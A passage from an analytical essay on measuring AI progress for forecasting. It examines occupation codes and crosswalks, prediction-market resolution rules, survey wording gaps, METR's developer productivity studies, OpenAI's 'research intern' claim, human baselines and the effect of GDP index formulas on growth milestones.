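The SOC classifies jobs by the work done, so a new title alone shouldn't change anyone's code. But in household surveys, the people who assign the codes see only a very brief description of each person's duties and usually can't call back to ask for more, so they have to rely on the job titles people give. Relabelling can't explain the whole American decline, because it would have left the total unchanged, and the total fell. Some of the losses were presumably real, but we can't tell how many from the two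 headcounts.

A question writer interested in the work itself can avoid much of this problem by asking about both occupations together. The codes 15-1251 and 15-1252 share their first five digits, so they belong to the same broad occupation, and movement between them doesn't change its total. The total also hides any real shift from one kind of work to the other, so it is better suited to a question about how many people make software than to one about who writes the code.

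### Two fallback rules

The Manifold market resolves Yes if the Bureau's data show that the number of programmers fell by at least 25% between 2022 and the start of 2032, and if either the Bureau or two credible third parties attribute the fall to AI. Traders put the chance at 80%. The criteria don't name a survey. The 27.5% fall is based on a list of just over 420 occupations, while the employer survey covers about 830, so the figure probably comes from another survey by the same agency. One series may pass the threshold years before the other.

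A trader asked what would happen if a future SOC had no exact equivalent of 15-1251. The market's creator thought this unlikely but said the market would then resolve "N/A", which cancels the bets. He argued that the Bureau draws such fine distinctions that only a like-for-like comparison would be meaningful.

If the codes change, Metaculus administrators will instead resolve the Hub's questions on the 2025 classification. Where necessary, they will map the new data back with a crosswalk, a table that matches the codes of one edition to those of another. A second Manifold market, on software developers, takes an approach between these two. It accepts the existing code "or a comparable classification if updated", which leaves room for dispute over what is comparable.

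The N/A rule never produces a wrong answer from mismatched codes, but it can pull forecasts down, as annulment does on Metaculus. An occupation has to be large enough for surveys to pick it up, so the committee is more likely to merge the programmers' code into another if programmers nearly vanish. If, to use invented numbers, the code disappears 30% of the time when programmer jobs fall by a quarter and 5% of the time when they don't, a trader who sees an 80% chance of the fall should price the market at about 75%. This distortion is modest, but it grows quickly if the link between decline and merger is stronger.

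The market's deadline of 1 January 2032 is also awkward. The Bureau usually publishes each May's estimates the following spring, so the latest available then would be for May 2030. If the survey switches codes as slowly as it did last time, those estimates will mix old and new codes, and it may be unclear whether 15-1251 still has an equivalent.

Metaculus' rule allows the questions to be scored despite the code change, which matters when people have waited ten years for a score. It is the better rule when a code only gets a new number or name. When occupations merge or split, however, the accuracy of the answer depends on the crosswalk, and a bad crosswalk produces a number that looks ordinary, so nobody has a reason to question it.

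### Where crosswalk shares come from, and why they age

The Census Bureau publishes crosswalks between editions of the SOC, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* on the employer survey mentions. A simple crosswalk lists which codes correspond. If a new code combines workers from several old ones, someone also has to estimate what share of its workers would have been in each old code.

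The natural way to do this is to double-code a sample of workers' job descriptions from an overlap period. Trained coders give each description both an old code and a new code. Suppose 500 of the records fall under a new code N, and 200 of those also fall under an old code O. The estimated share of N's workers who belong to O is then 40%. To estimate employment in O in a later year, a statistician multiplies the number of workers in N by 0.4. If O's workers went to several new codes, the statistician does this for each and adds the results.

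Mapping employment in a new code N back to an old code O requires the share of workers in N who come from O. It is easy to calculate the share of workers in O who move to N by mistake, which is 100% if N is O's only successor.

Now suppose that O had 100,000 workers in 2025, and that N has 200,000 in 2030. With a share of 40%, the estimate for O is 80,000, so the question resolves to a fall of 20%. But if only 20% of the workers in N still do what O covered, the correct figure is 40,000 and the fall is 60%. In general, for a share s, the change is

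(200,000 × s)/100,000 − 1 = 2s − 1

Each percentage point of error in the share therefore moves the answer by two points.

Some of the error comes from sampling. With 500 double-coded records, the 95% margin on a share of 40% is about 4 points either way, so the estimated fall ranges from 11% to 29%. A bigger sample would reduce this error, but not the error that comes from the age of the share.

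To see how a share ages, suppose the overlap took place in 2028. N already had 200,000 workers then, 80,000 of them doing O's work and 120,000 doing something else. Over the next two years AI eliminates half of O's jobs while the other work grows:

| | 2028, when coders estimated the share | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in N | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Of these, doing O's work | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Doing other work | 120,000 | 160,000 |
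| True share of O | 40% | 20% |
| Estimate for O with the 2028 share | 80,000 | 80,000 |

The estimate for O doesn't change between 2028 and 2030 because employment in N doesn't change. A fixed share forces O to grow or shrink at the same rate as N, the new code it joined. That would be reasonable if AI affected everyone in N equally. But whoever asked about O wanted to know how AI would affect that kind of work specifically, and the crosswalk removes that information. In the measurement model, this means the relation between the indicator and the construct has drifted, even though the formula is the same.

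The remedy is to double-code a fresh sample in 2030. This costs money, and it works only as long as coders can still apply the old definitions. By 2035 they might have to decide whether someone who supervises a hundred software agents would have been a programmer or a developer under a 2018 manual. Two careful coders could disagree, and a larger sample would not settle the question. If the overlap falls around 2028, the shares will be at most a couple of years old for the Hub's 2030 questions but about seven years old for the 2035 questions, so the 2035 questions are much more exposed to outdated shares.

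### The agency's warnings about trends

Even without a new SOC, the employer survey does not measure change very well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that pooling three years of data limits the survey's use for time series. The May 2025 estimates, for instance, combine six rounds of data collection from November 2022 to May 2025. Pooling improves the estimates for small occupations but blurs sudden changes.

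Suppose employers everywhere cut programmers' share of their staff by 30% in the summer of 2029. Four of the six rounds behind the May 2030 estimates would predate the cut. If all six rounds counted equally, the official fall would be 10%. The real understatement should be somewhat smaller, because the Bureau favours recent answers when it fills in data for workplaces that gave no usable answers. A steady decline would be understated less, since the starting figure lags by about as much as the final one.

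The Bureau has also changed its methods several times. In 2017 it replaced 21 detailed occupations with broader ones and reduced the sample, and in 2021 it introduced a new statistical model. *OEWS Wages*, a guide from California's Employment Development Department, lists changes in methods, data collection and occupational codes among the reasons comparisons over time are less useful. Only 66.2% of the eligible workplaces in the May 2025 sample responded. For a workplace without usable data, the Bureau usually predicts the mix of occupations from about ten similar ones that did respond. If companies that adopt AI early are less likely to respond, or differ from similar workplaces in ways the model doesn't account for, the estimates will miss some of the change.

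The survey excludes the self-employed, so a developer who leaves a company and sells the same work back to it as a freelancer drops out of the count. This matters for software, where AI could let one person do what used to take a team. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers* list a rise in self-employment as a reason to expect a lower count, and the possible merging of developer roles as a source of uncertainty.

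Apart from an outdated crosswalk, none of these problems is likely to hide a steady fall of 60%. They matter more for a fall of 10%, about what the median forecaster expects for software developers by 2035, because a change of method or a shift to freelancing could account for much of a fall that small.

### What a headcount misses about decisions

If all the codes stayed fixed and every employer answered, the Hub would accurately show how many people have jobs in each occupation, but it would still show little about what those people decide. One forecaster quoted by Metaculus expects that the Bureau may come to count as work some activities that would look more like leisure today. Others mention "dark leisure", in which people remain at work but do something else with the time that AI saves them. In both cases, the number of people employed does not fall even though people contribute less.

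The Bureau of Labor Statistics published a new set of AI exposure ratings for occupations in August 2026, but they don't fill this gap. The Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* states that the ratings don't distinguish automation (AI that replaces a person's work) from augmentation (AI that helps with it). They also aren't forecasts of job losses.

Two hypothetical companies each had 100 software developers in 2025. At the first, all 100 are still there in 2035, but they approve 99 of every 100 changes that AI proposes, mostly without reading them. At the second, 30 remain, and they choose what the company builds and reject a third of what AI proposes. Developer employment is unchanged at the first company and down 70% at the second, yet people have far more control over the software at the second. The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) would put all 130 developers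 under the same code, because it classifies people by the work they perform and doesn't record whether anyone acts on their judgment.

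## The human worker as a yardstick

Many AI milestones compare AI directly with a worker instead of using headcounts. They are reached when AI does a job better or more cheaply than a person, or as well as a trainee. Unlike an occupation, "human worker" is not a category that a statistical office can redefine. But people now do their jobs with AI, so an author who writes "better than a human worker" has to decide whether that worker has AI too. The best-known survey question on the subject doesn't specify this.

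### Every task or every occupation

The question comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues contacted people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, responded (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

The survey asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked others about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions excluded work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and covered what is feasible rather than what companies would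 adopt. Both also required the machines to be unaided, but neither specified whether the human workers were unaided too.

This is the survey behind the 69-year gap that Sarma and colleagues discuss. As AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains, respondents received their version of a question at random. The task question went to 1,714 people and the occupation question to 774, so the gap must come from the questions and not from the people who answered them. It has also appeared in every edition with published dates. These are the years by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance:

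| Edition | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Taken literally, the answers put the two milestones in an impossible order. Machines that can do every task can do the tasks of every occupation, so full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap, but they mention some possible causes. For example, only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so the people who got the occupation question may have expected a catastrophe.

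The raw answers reanalysed in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) make this unlikely to be the main reason. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task within 40 years, but only a 10% chance that they could do every occupation within 50. If disruption were the only difference between the questions, the 10% would have to be at least half the chance of no disruption, which could therefore be at most 20%. The typical AI researcher would then have to think that a major disruption of science was at least 80% likely.

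The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before the occupation question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name one of the last occupations machines would be able to replace. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. Grace and colleagues also suspected, from testing the questions, that some people included physical work only when they thought about occupations, or answered about adoption despite the instruction. Putting the same four occupations before the task question could test whether order matters.

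Readers have mostly heard only the date for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither. He recommends pooling the answers to the two questions, which produces a median of 2073. Pooling is reasonable if the questions are different wordings of the same question, but if respondents understood them differently, 2073 doesn't answer either one.

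The 2023 forecasts are now mostly of historical interest. Respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, but Ajeya Cotra counted more than a dozen open questions that AI agents had settled by August 2026. AI Impacts has since released results from its 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

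### Parity on a sample of tasks

The respondents who gave later dates for occupations may have had good reason, because AI can match professionals on a good sample of tasks without being able to do their jobs. OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark of realistic work tasks from across the US economy, with the help of hundreds of experts. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark came out. Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better still. Yet AI's effects on the economy remained small in February 2026.

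This could just mean that companies were slow. Firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology, so the effects might have been small even if the models could do whole jobs. Epoch AI gives more weight to the difference between benchmark tasks and real work. A benchmark has to be quick to run and grade, which favours clean, self-contained tasks, and much real work isn't like that.

To get closer to real work, the article's author spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each of three tasks from the job. Claude Code built a working copy of an interactive economic model, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after two rounds of feedback with about forty comments in total, it still had so many small errors that the author would rather have started again. ChatGPT's browser agent moved the text of an article to a newsletter site but made up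 the footnotes. One person's trial of early-2026 models is weak evidence, and newer models may well do better. Still, the trial points to missing abilities and not just slow adoption, because the author was trying hard to use the tools.

Even when AI matches experts on some tasks, the gain in output also depends on how much of the working week those tasks fill. Suppose that tasks a benchmark can sample take up 20 hours of a 40-hour week. AI now does all of them at an expert's level, and the worker needs five hours to check the results. The old week's work then takes 25 hours, so output per worker rises by 60%. That would be a huge gain for any economy, but people would still have to do the other 20 hours of work.

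The work people do in those hours changes too. Epoch AI uses its own podcast as an example. If Claude gets better than the staff at preparing questions, the hard part of the job becomes asking good follow-ups during the recording. A list of what podcast hosts did in 2025 would then describe the part of the job that people no longer do, and an AI that could do everything on the list might still not be able to host.

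### Developers who won't work without AI

One way to measure how much AI helps is to have the same workers do some tasks with AI and some without. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has done this twice with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each one, and the developers recorded how long each task took.

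In the first study, which ran from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant finds it plausible that developers were slower while believing they were faster, and adds that they mostly used models like Claude 3.5 and 3.7 and that the tasks were of a selected kind.

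METR began a second study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first study now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). But METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI.

Some developers refused to take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. The randomisation was still sound for the tasks developers submitted, but these were no longer typical of their work.

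An example with invented numbers shows the direction of the bias. A group of developers has 100 tasks, each of which takes ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on some tasks and 80% on others. The developers submit all the tasks on which AI helps a little and hold back most of those on which it helps a lot:

| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which AI saves 10% | 60 | 30 |
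| Tasks on which AI saves 80% | 40 | 70 |
| Tasks with an 80% saving that developers submit | 10 | 5 |
| True average saving | 38% | 59% |
| Saving in the experiment | 20% | 20% |

The experiment understates the saving in both years. Worse, it shows no change between them, even though AI has become far more useful. This is because developers hold back more of their work from the experiment as the tools improve. Developers who refuse to take part bias the result in the same way if they are the ones who gain most.

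METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound, which seems right. Developers were also less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they mostly gave up on the long ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is. Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers ran several agents at once and couldn't tell how much time to record for each task, and some did better or more thorough work in one condition than in the other.

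The size of the bias remains unclear. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, puts the overall speedup at 6%, or about 20% under assumptions its author chose to produce a high estimate. Developers' own estimates can't settle the question because they were so wrong in the first study.

People stayed away partly because AI is useful and partly because METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour between the studies, which METR accepts was a factor. A better-paid study could probably still recruit people to work without AI, but the pay needed will keep rising as they lose more by giving it up.

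### OpenAI's research intern

A job title can serve as a yardstick without any experiment. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on track for an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025).

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared the first target met "according to our measurements", and Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI had met it by the company's own metrics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

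The post offers several kinds of evidence:

- By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked.
- The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.
- Between January and July, agents succeeded more often at tasks of several levels of difficulty, according to an AI classifier that looked at the outcomes.
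- Researchers ran more experiments each, though OpenAI notes that they also had much more computing power.
- Fewer researchers asked colleagues for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions.

Most of this shows that researchers use agents heavily, not that an agent can do an intern's work. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not the agent produces anything useful. If a new agent did the same work in half the time, the figure would fall from 3.1 to about 1.6 even though the technology had improved. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly points out that the figure reflects how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

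The success rates are more relevant, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to intervene at least once. Those tasks would also take at most one working day, while the definition refers to a few days.

OpenAI probably met its definition anyway, because the definition requires no particular success rate and includes human direction, so an agent that needs frequent help can still qualify. But "intern" suggests much more. Companies take on human interns partly because they learn on the job and may become researchers, and a system could do every well-defined task without doing either. Anyone who had forecast the arrival of a "research intern" in 2025 would have needed to know which sense of the term OpenAI meant.

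It also isn't clear whether the few days are for a researcher working with or without agents. OpenAI's researchers now use agents throughout the day, so a task that takes one of them three days in 2026 might have taken weeks in 2024. If the yardstick is a researcher with agents, the same words describe a harder target every year.

According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a system. It also notes that high-level planning is only a small part of what agents write. This is some, though not strong, evidence that people still make these decisions, since a one-line recommendation about what to study can matter more than a million lines of code. The next target, an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, will be harder to judge unless OpenAI decides beforehand how much of this work a system must do to count as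 one.

### Which human to compare with

An author can compare AI with people who work without it, with people who use whatever tools are current, or with a sample of human work recorded at a fixed date. The choice can move a milestone by years. In this invented example, the figures are tasks of equal quality completed in a week:

| Year | Person without AI | Person with current tools | Sample recorded in 2026 | AI alone |
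|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| 2028 | 8 | 18 | 10 | 9 |
| 2030 | 7 | 24 | 10 | 15 |
| 2034 | 6 | 40 | 10 | 40 |

By 2028, AI alone has overtaken people who work without AI. By 2030 it has passed the recorded sample, but it doesn't match people who use current tools until 2034.

It seems natural to measure what AI can do by comparing it with people who work without it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, do this with their "superhuman AI researcher" milestone, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They expect it in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. A company is unlikely to assemble such a team to test this, so somebody would have to judge whether AI had reached the milestone.

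People also get worse at working without AI as they get used to having it, which is why the first column of the table falls. One developer in METR's second study compared going back to working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. In the example, AI overtakes people working without it in 2028 partly because they are out of practice. If they were still as good as they were in 2026, AI would not yet have overtaken them.

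People with current tools are much easier to observe because that is how they already work. But a person who has the AI can always hand in its work unchanged, so AI alone can do better only if the person makes the work slower, more expensive or worse. This does happen, and METR's first study found that developers with AI could be slower than developers without it. The comparison therefore tests whether the person still adds anything, which suits an author who wants to know whether people are still needed. It is a poor measure of AI's progress because the baseline rises whenever the tools improve.

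A recorded sample avoids both problems, and some surveys already fix a date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compared machines with the median person paid in 2019 to do each task in O*NET, a US database of occupations. To count as human-level, AI had to beat that person on more than 90% of the tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asks about AI that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, "based on 2025 performance", in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050.

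Naming 2025 defines the standard but doesn't preserve the evidence needed to apply it. In 2050 the panel would need to know how well a good accountant worked in 2025, and unless somebody had kept the accountant's work, its members would have to rely on memory. Many professionals were already using AI in 2025, so 2019 is the cleaner baseline, but it is too late to collect new data from that year.

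Even a well-kept sample becomes less useful over time, because some of its tasks will disappear from the economy and developers can train on it once it is public. It is best to keep part of the sample secret and to accept that it measures AI against a past worker rather than anyone's present job.

A milestone that requires AI to be cheaper than human workers should also use the wages of a stated year, adjusted for inflation. Otherwise, it could be met one year and missed the next. Suppose AI does a task for $20 and a person does it for $30. If competition from AI then pushes the person's price down to $15, AI is no longer cheaper, even though its price and performance haven't changed.

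An author who wants a yardstick that will last until 2040 should therefore arrange for somebody to record human work now. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and tasks chosen by the researchers. Assigning tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones on which AI helps most, but the tasks would be less like the developers' own work, and the keenest users of AI might still refuse to take part. The same sessions could include people using current tools, and researchers could repeat them every year or two for as long as anyone will still work without AI. Researchers would then have measured unaided workers and workers with AI tools over the same period, leaving a record of the gap between these two yardsticks for when unaided workers can no longer be found.

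## Economic growth as a sign of transformative AI

A milestone based on economic growth doesn't require a comparison with human workers. Statistical offices could keep calculating an economy's output even if people did none of the work, so growth is an attractive measure for forecasts that run to 2040 and beyond.

Ajeya Cotra proposed a definition of this kind in a draft report on AI timelines, which the Metaculus user nostramus quotes in a question about growth. World output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, so growth sped up tenfold over the industrial revolution. By analogy, Cotra thinks of transformative AI as software that would speed up growth tenfold if people used it wherever it was profitable. The world economy now grows by 2% to 3% a year, so growth would have to reach 20% to 30% a year, and the economy would more than double within four years.

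Growth that fast has no precedent, but there is an argument for expecting it. For most of history, more output fed more people, who then produced more output. This loop weakened when people stopped having more children as their incomes rose. Software could restore it because companies can add AI workers much faster than parents can raise children, as Matthew Barnett argues in a passage quoted in the economist Bryan Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet*. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that Roodman's model, fitted to the long-run history of world output, gave a 50% chance that growth would reach 30% a year by 2043.

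### What the bets and questions require

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a wager from August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is 15% or more above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. The odds imply a 20% chance of this happening.

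The bettors anticipated several problems. They compare with the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They name the exact series, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still divide by the number of humans. If the BEA abandons the series, a neutral arbiter will decide. It is less clear what happens if the BEA keeps the series but changes how it adjusts AI prices for quality, since there would still be an official figure.

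*Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, a Manifold market, resolves yes if world output in some year before 2035 is more than 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. It accepts inflation-adjusted figures from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the United Nations or another credible institution, but doesn't specify the formula for adding up different goods. Traders put the chance of this growth at 25% in May 2025.

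Forecasts of transformative AI and of this sort of growth are hard to reconcile. The median date on Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI* (2023) moved from June 2037 in July 2025 to May 2040 in February 2026, when Longterm Wiki saved a copy. The median date for world output first exceeding 130% of any earlier year's was then October 2059. Forecasters seem to expect transformative AI almost 20 years before the kind of growth that Cotra uses to define it, though different people may have answered the two questions.

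They also disagree about the same event. Barnett has bet Caplan that world output will pass the 130% mark by 2043. In 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* gave Barnett about a 15% chance. In July of that year, a second Manifold market, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, which runs to 2043, stood at 45%. On a companion question to Barnett's *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030* (2020), the median forecast for the highest growth rate in any year of this century was only 11.2%.

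### Three growth rates for one economy

Nominal output is the value of everything an economy produces at current prices. Real output removes the effect of price changes to measure how much people produced. This is easy with one good. With several, a statistician has to weight each one, usually by its price. But prices change, so the answer depends on which year's prices the statistician uses.

Write p₀ and q₀ for the price and quantity of a good in the first year and p₁ and q₁ for the second, and let Σ mean a sum over all goods. The three standard quantity indices are:

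- Laspeyres, which uses the first year's prices: L = Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀
- Paasche, which uses the second year's prices: P = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀
- Fisher, the geometric mean of the two: F = √(L × P)

Consider an invented economy that makes 95 units of ordinary goods and 5 units of AI services, all at a price of 1. A year later it makes 50 units of AI services at a price of 0.1, and nothing else has changed. People spent 100 in the first year and 95 + 50 × 0.1 = 100 in the second, so nominal growth is zero. Real growth is as follows:

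| Index | Calculation | Real growth |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | (95 + 50) / (95 + 5) = 1.45 | 45% |
| Paasche | (95 + 5) / (95 + 0.5) = 1.047 | 4.7% |
| Fisher | √(1.45 × 1.047) = 1.23 | 23% |

A question with a 30% threshold would resolve Yes under Laspeyres and No under the other two, though all three calculations are correct. At the old prices, AI services were 5% of the economy, so their tenfold growth adds a lot to the total. At the new prices, the original 5 units were worth only 0.5, so the same growth adds much less.

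### What chaining does

Suppose the same thing happens the next year, with AI output rising to 500 and its price falling to 0.01. At the original prices, total output grows 310% in one year, from 145 to 595, because each unit of AI still counts as much as it did when AI was scarce. To avoid this, statisticians chain the index. They compare each year only with the one before, using prices from those two years, and multiply the results. A chained Fisher index, the type the BEA uses, rises 23% in each year and 52% over both.

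Chaining is necessary because old prices eventually produce absurd totals. Jess Riedel gives an example in a comment on Trammell (2025), *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*. A transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, and the world now makes almost a sextillion (10²¹) a year. At the 1949 price, a year's transistors would be worth billions of times the world's actual economic output.

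But chaining also requires choosing how often to update the prices. Suppose AI output in the invented economy rises from 5 to 50 by the same percentage each quarter, while its price falls so that spending on it stays at 5. A Fisher index with a single yearly link gives 23% growth, as before. With quarterly links it gives 13%. If MacAskill and Moll had bet on this economy, MacAskill would have won with the yearly link, but quarterly links would have left him short of 15%.

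As the links get shorter, real growth approaches an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by their shares of spending. AI output can therefore grow extremely fast without much effect on total growth if people spend little on it.

This is roughly the situation in the United States. Korinek and McKelvey, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, estimate that the American AI economy was worth about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. That is about 0.8% of a $30 trillion economy. If all of it were final output and its share of spending stayed the same, it would add about 22 percentage points to a year's growth under Laspeyres, 11 under Fisher and less than one under Paasche. These figures are too high because much AI is an input that companies use to make other things, but they show how much measured growth depends on the formula.

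They also depend on the quality adjustment. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) explains the usual method, hedonic adjustment, in which statisticians treat a product as a set of characteristics and track the price of a fixed set. By this method, the price of computers fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018, although buyers' bills didn't fall by that much. Choosing which characteristics to hold fixed is harder for an AI model. A model that can prove a theorem its predecessor couldn't is better, but it is hard to say whether it is twice as good or a thousand times as good.

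### Goods with no earlier price

If the invented economy had made no AI services in the first year, the Laspeyres index would need a first-year price for something nobody sold. Economists can use the price at which demand would have been zero, but they have to estimate it. If that price was 1, growth is (95 + 50)/95 − 1, or 53%. If it was 10, growth is 526%. The Paasche index needs only the second year's prices and gives 5.3%.

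Statisticians usually add a new product to the price index some time after its launch, so they miss most of what people gained when it first appeared. Free software is the extreme case because it has no price even later. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues try to capture these missed gains with GDP-B, which they estimate by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a product.

Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect signs of an AI transformation to be hard to see in current statistics. Better surveys and quality adjustments would help. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks there is also a problem that no improvement in measurement can fix.

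### Can output explode without GDP growth?

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) accepts that GDP is a good guide to prosperity for comparing countries, or different years in the same country, but questions its use for comparing possible futures. Real GDP is certain to track what people want only if everyone has the same preferences and divides spending in the same way however rich they become. This condition fails because a starving person spends a far larger share on basic food than a billionaire does.

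Without those conditions, a new good can make everyone better off and still slow growth. Suppose an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. People have plenty of food, so they spend a growing share of their money on music. Real GDP growth falls towards 1%, although people have just as much food as they would have had without the music. If the quartets then vanish, real GDP drops below that of an economy that never had them, even though both economies have exactly the same goods.

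In his 2025 post, Trammell applies this to full automation. People start with one good, whose output grows by 2% a year. A technological advance then automates all production and makes a second good possible. Extra units of the old good are worth less and less to people, while every unit of the new one is worth the same. For 14 years productivity grows by 30% a year, and people put all the extra capacity into the new good, until they consume 66 units of it and one of the old. After that, output of the old good doubles every year, while productivity in making the new one stops improving. Each doubling halves the old good's price, so it keeps a constant 1/67 of spending. GDP growth is then 100%/67, or 1.5% a year, slower than the 2% before automation. Without the new good, it would have been 100%.

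This resembles Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a growing share of an economy. In Trammell's example, growth slows even though machines can do everything, whereas people who cite Baumol in debates about AI usually mean that some service will still need humans.

Riedel replied that the result comes almost entirely from the assumed preferences, and that past growth is still a reasonable guide. Preferences could have had such a kink at any point in history, and there is little reason to think AI in particular will reveal it. Riedel expects fast GDP growth as long as some people want things without an obvious limit, such as exploring other galaxies. Trammell answered that the timing needn't be a coincidence, because technology that can automate everything will probably also create goods that people couldn't otherwise make. But he would be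 surprised if this effect alone outweighed the boost from automation, and he notes that new goods could also speed up growth.

Trammell's own central case for a fully automated world is growth six or seven orders of magnitude faster than today's. If robots can build everything, including more robots, their number grows at a yearly rate of s × A, where A is how many robots one robot can build in a year and s is the share of output that goes into new robots. Some octopuses multiply 250,000-fold a year, so A could in principle be enormous. Trammell calls this a powerful argument.

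He gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, permanently holds growth to at most ten times its current rate. In the other two thirds of cases, he gives a one in four chance that growth still never exceeds that rate. The total is 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3, or about one half. Ten times the current rate is also Cotra's threshold. So an economist who thinks full automation will probably happen gives roughly even odds that growth never passes the rate meant to identify it. However, he means a rate sustained until output has grown tenfold, and a single exceptional year above the threshold would be easier to reach.

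Forecasters on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) were similarly divided. In October 2025 they gave a 58% chance of at least one year of 30% growth in the 15 years after human-level AI.

Caplan doubts explosive growth for a more familiar reason. He thinks shortages, politics and building permits will stop output from jumping by 30% in a year, however good the technology is. If he is right, AI will change the economy only gradually, whereas in Trammell's slow-growth cases it could change it enormously and fast. A question about explosive GDP growth would resolve No either way.

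### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), including Trammell, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast average US GDP growth for the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. They first gave their overall forecasts, then forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

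In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, cuts years of research to months or days, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. It has to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people do. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. The median forecasts for annual growth in 2045–2049 were:

| Group | Overall view | If AI progress is rapid | Range if rapid (10th to 90th percentile) |
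|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

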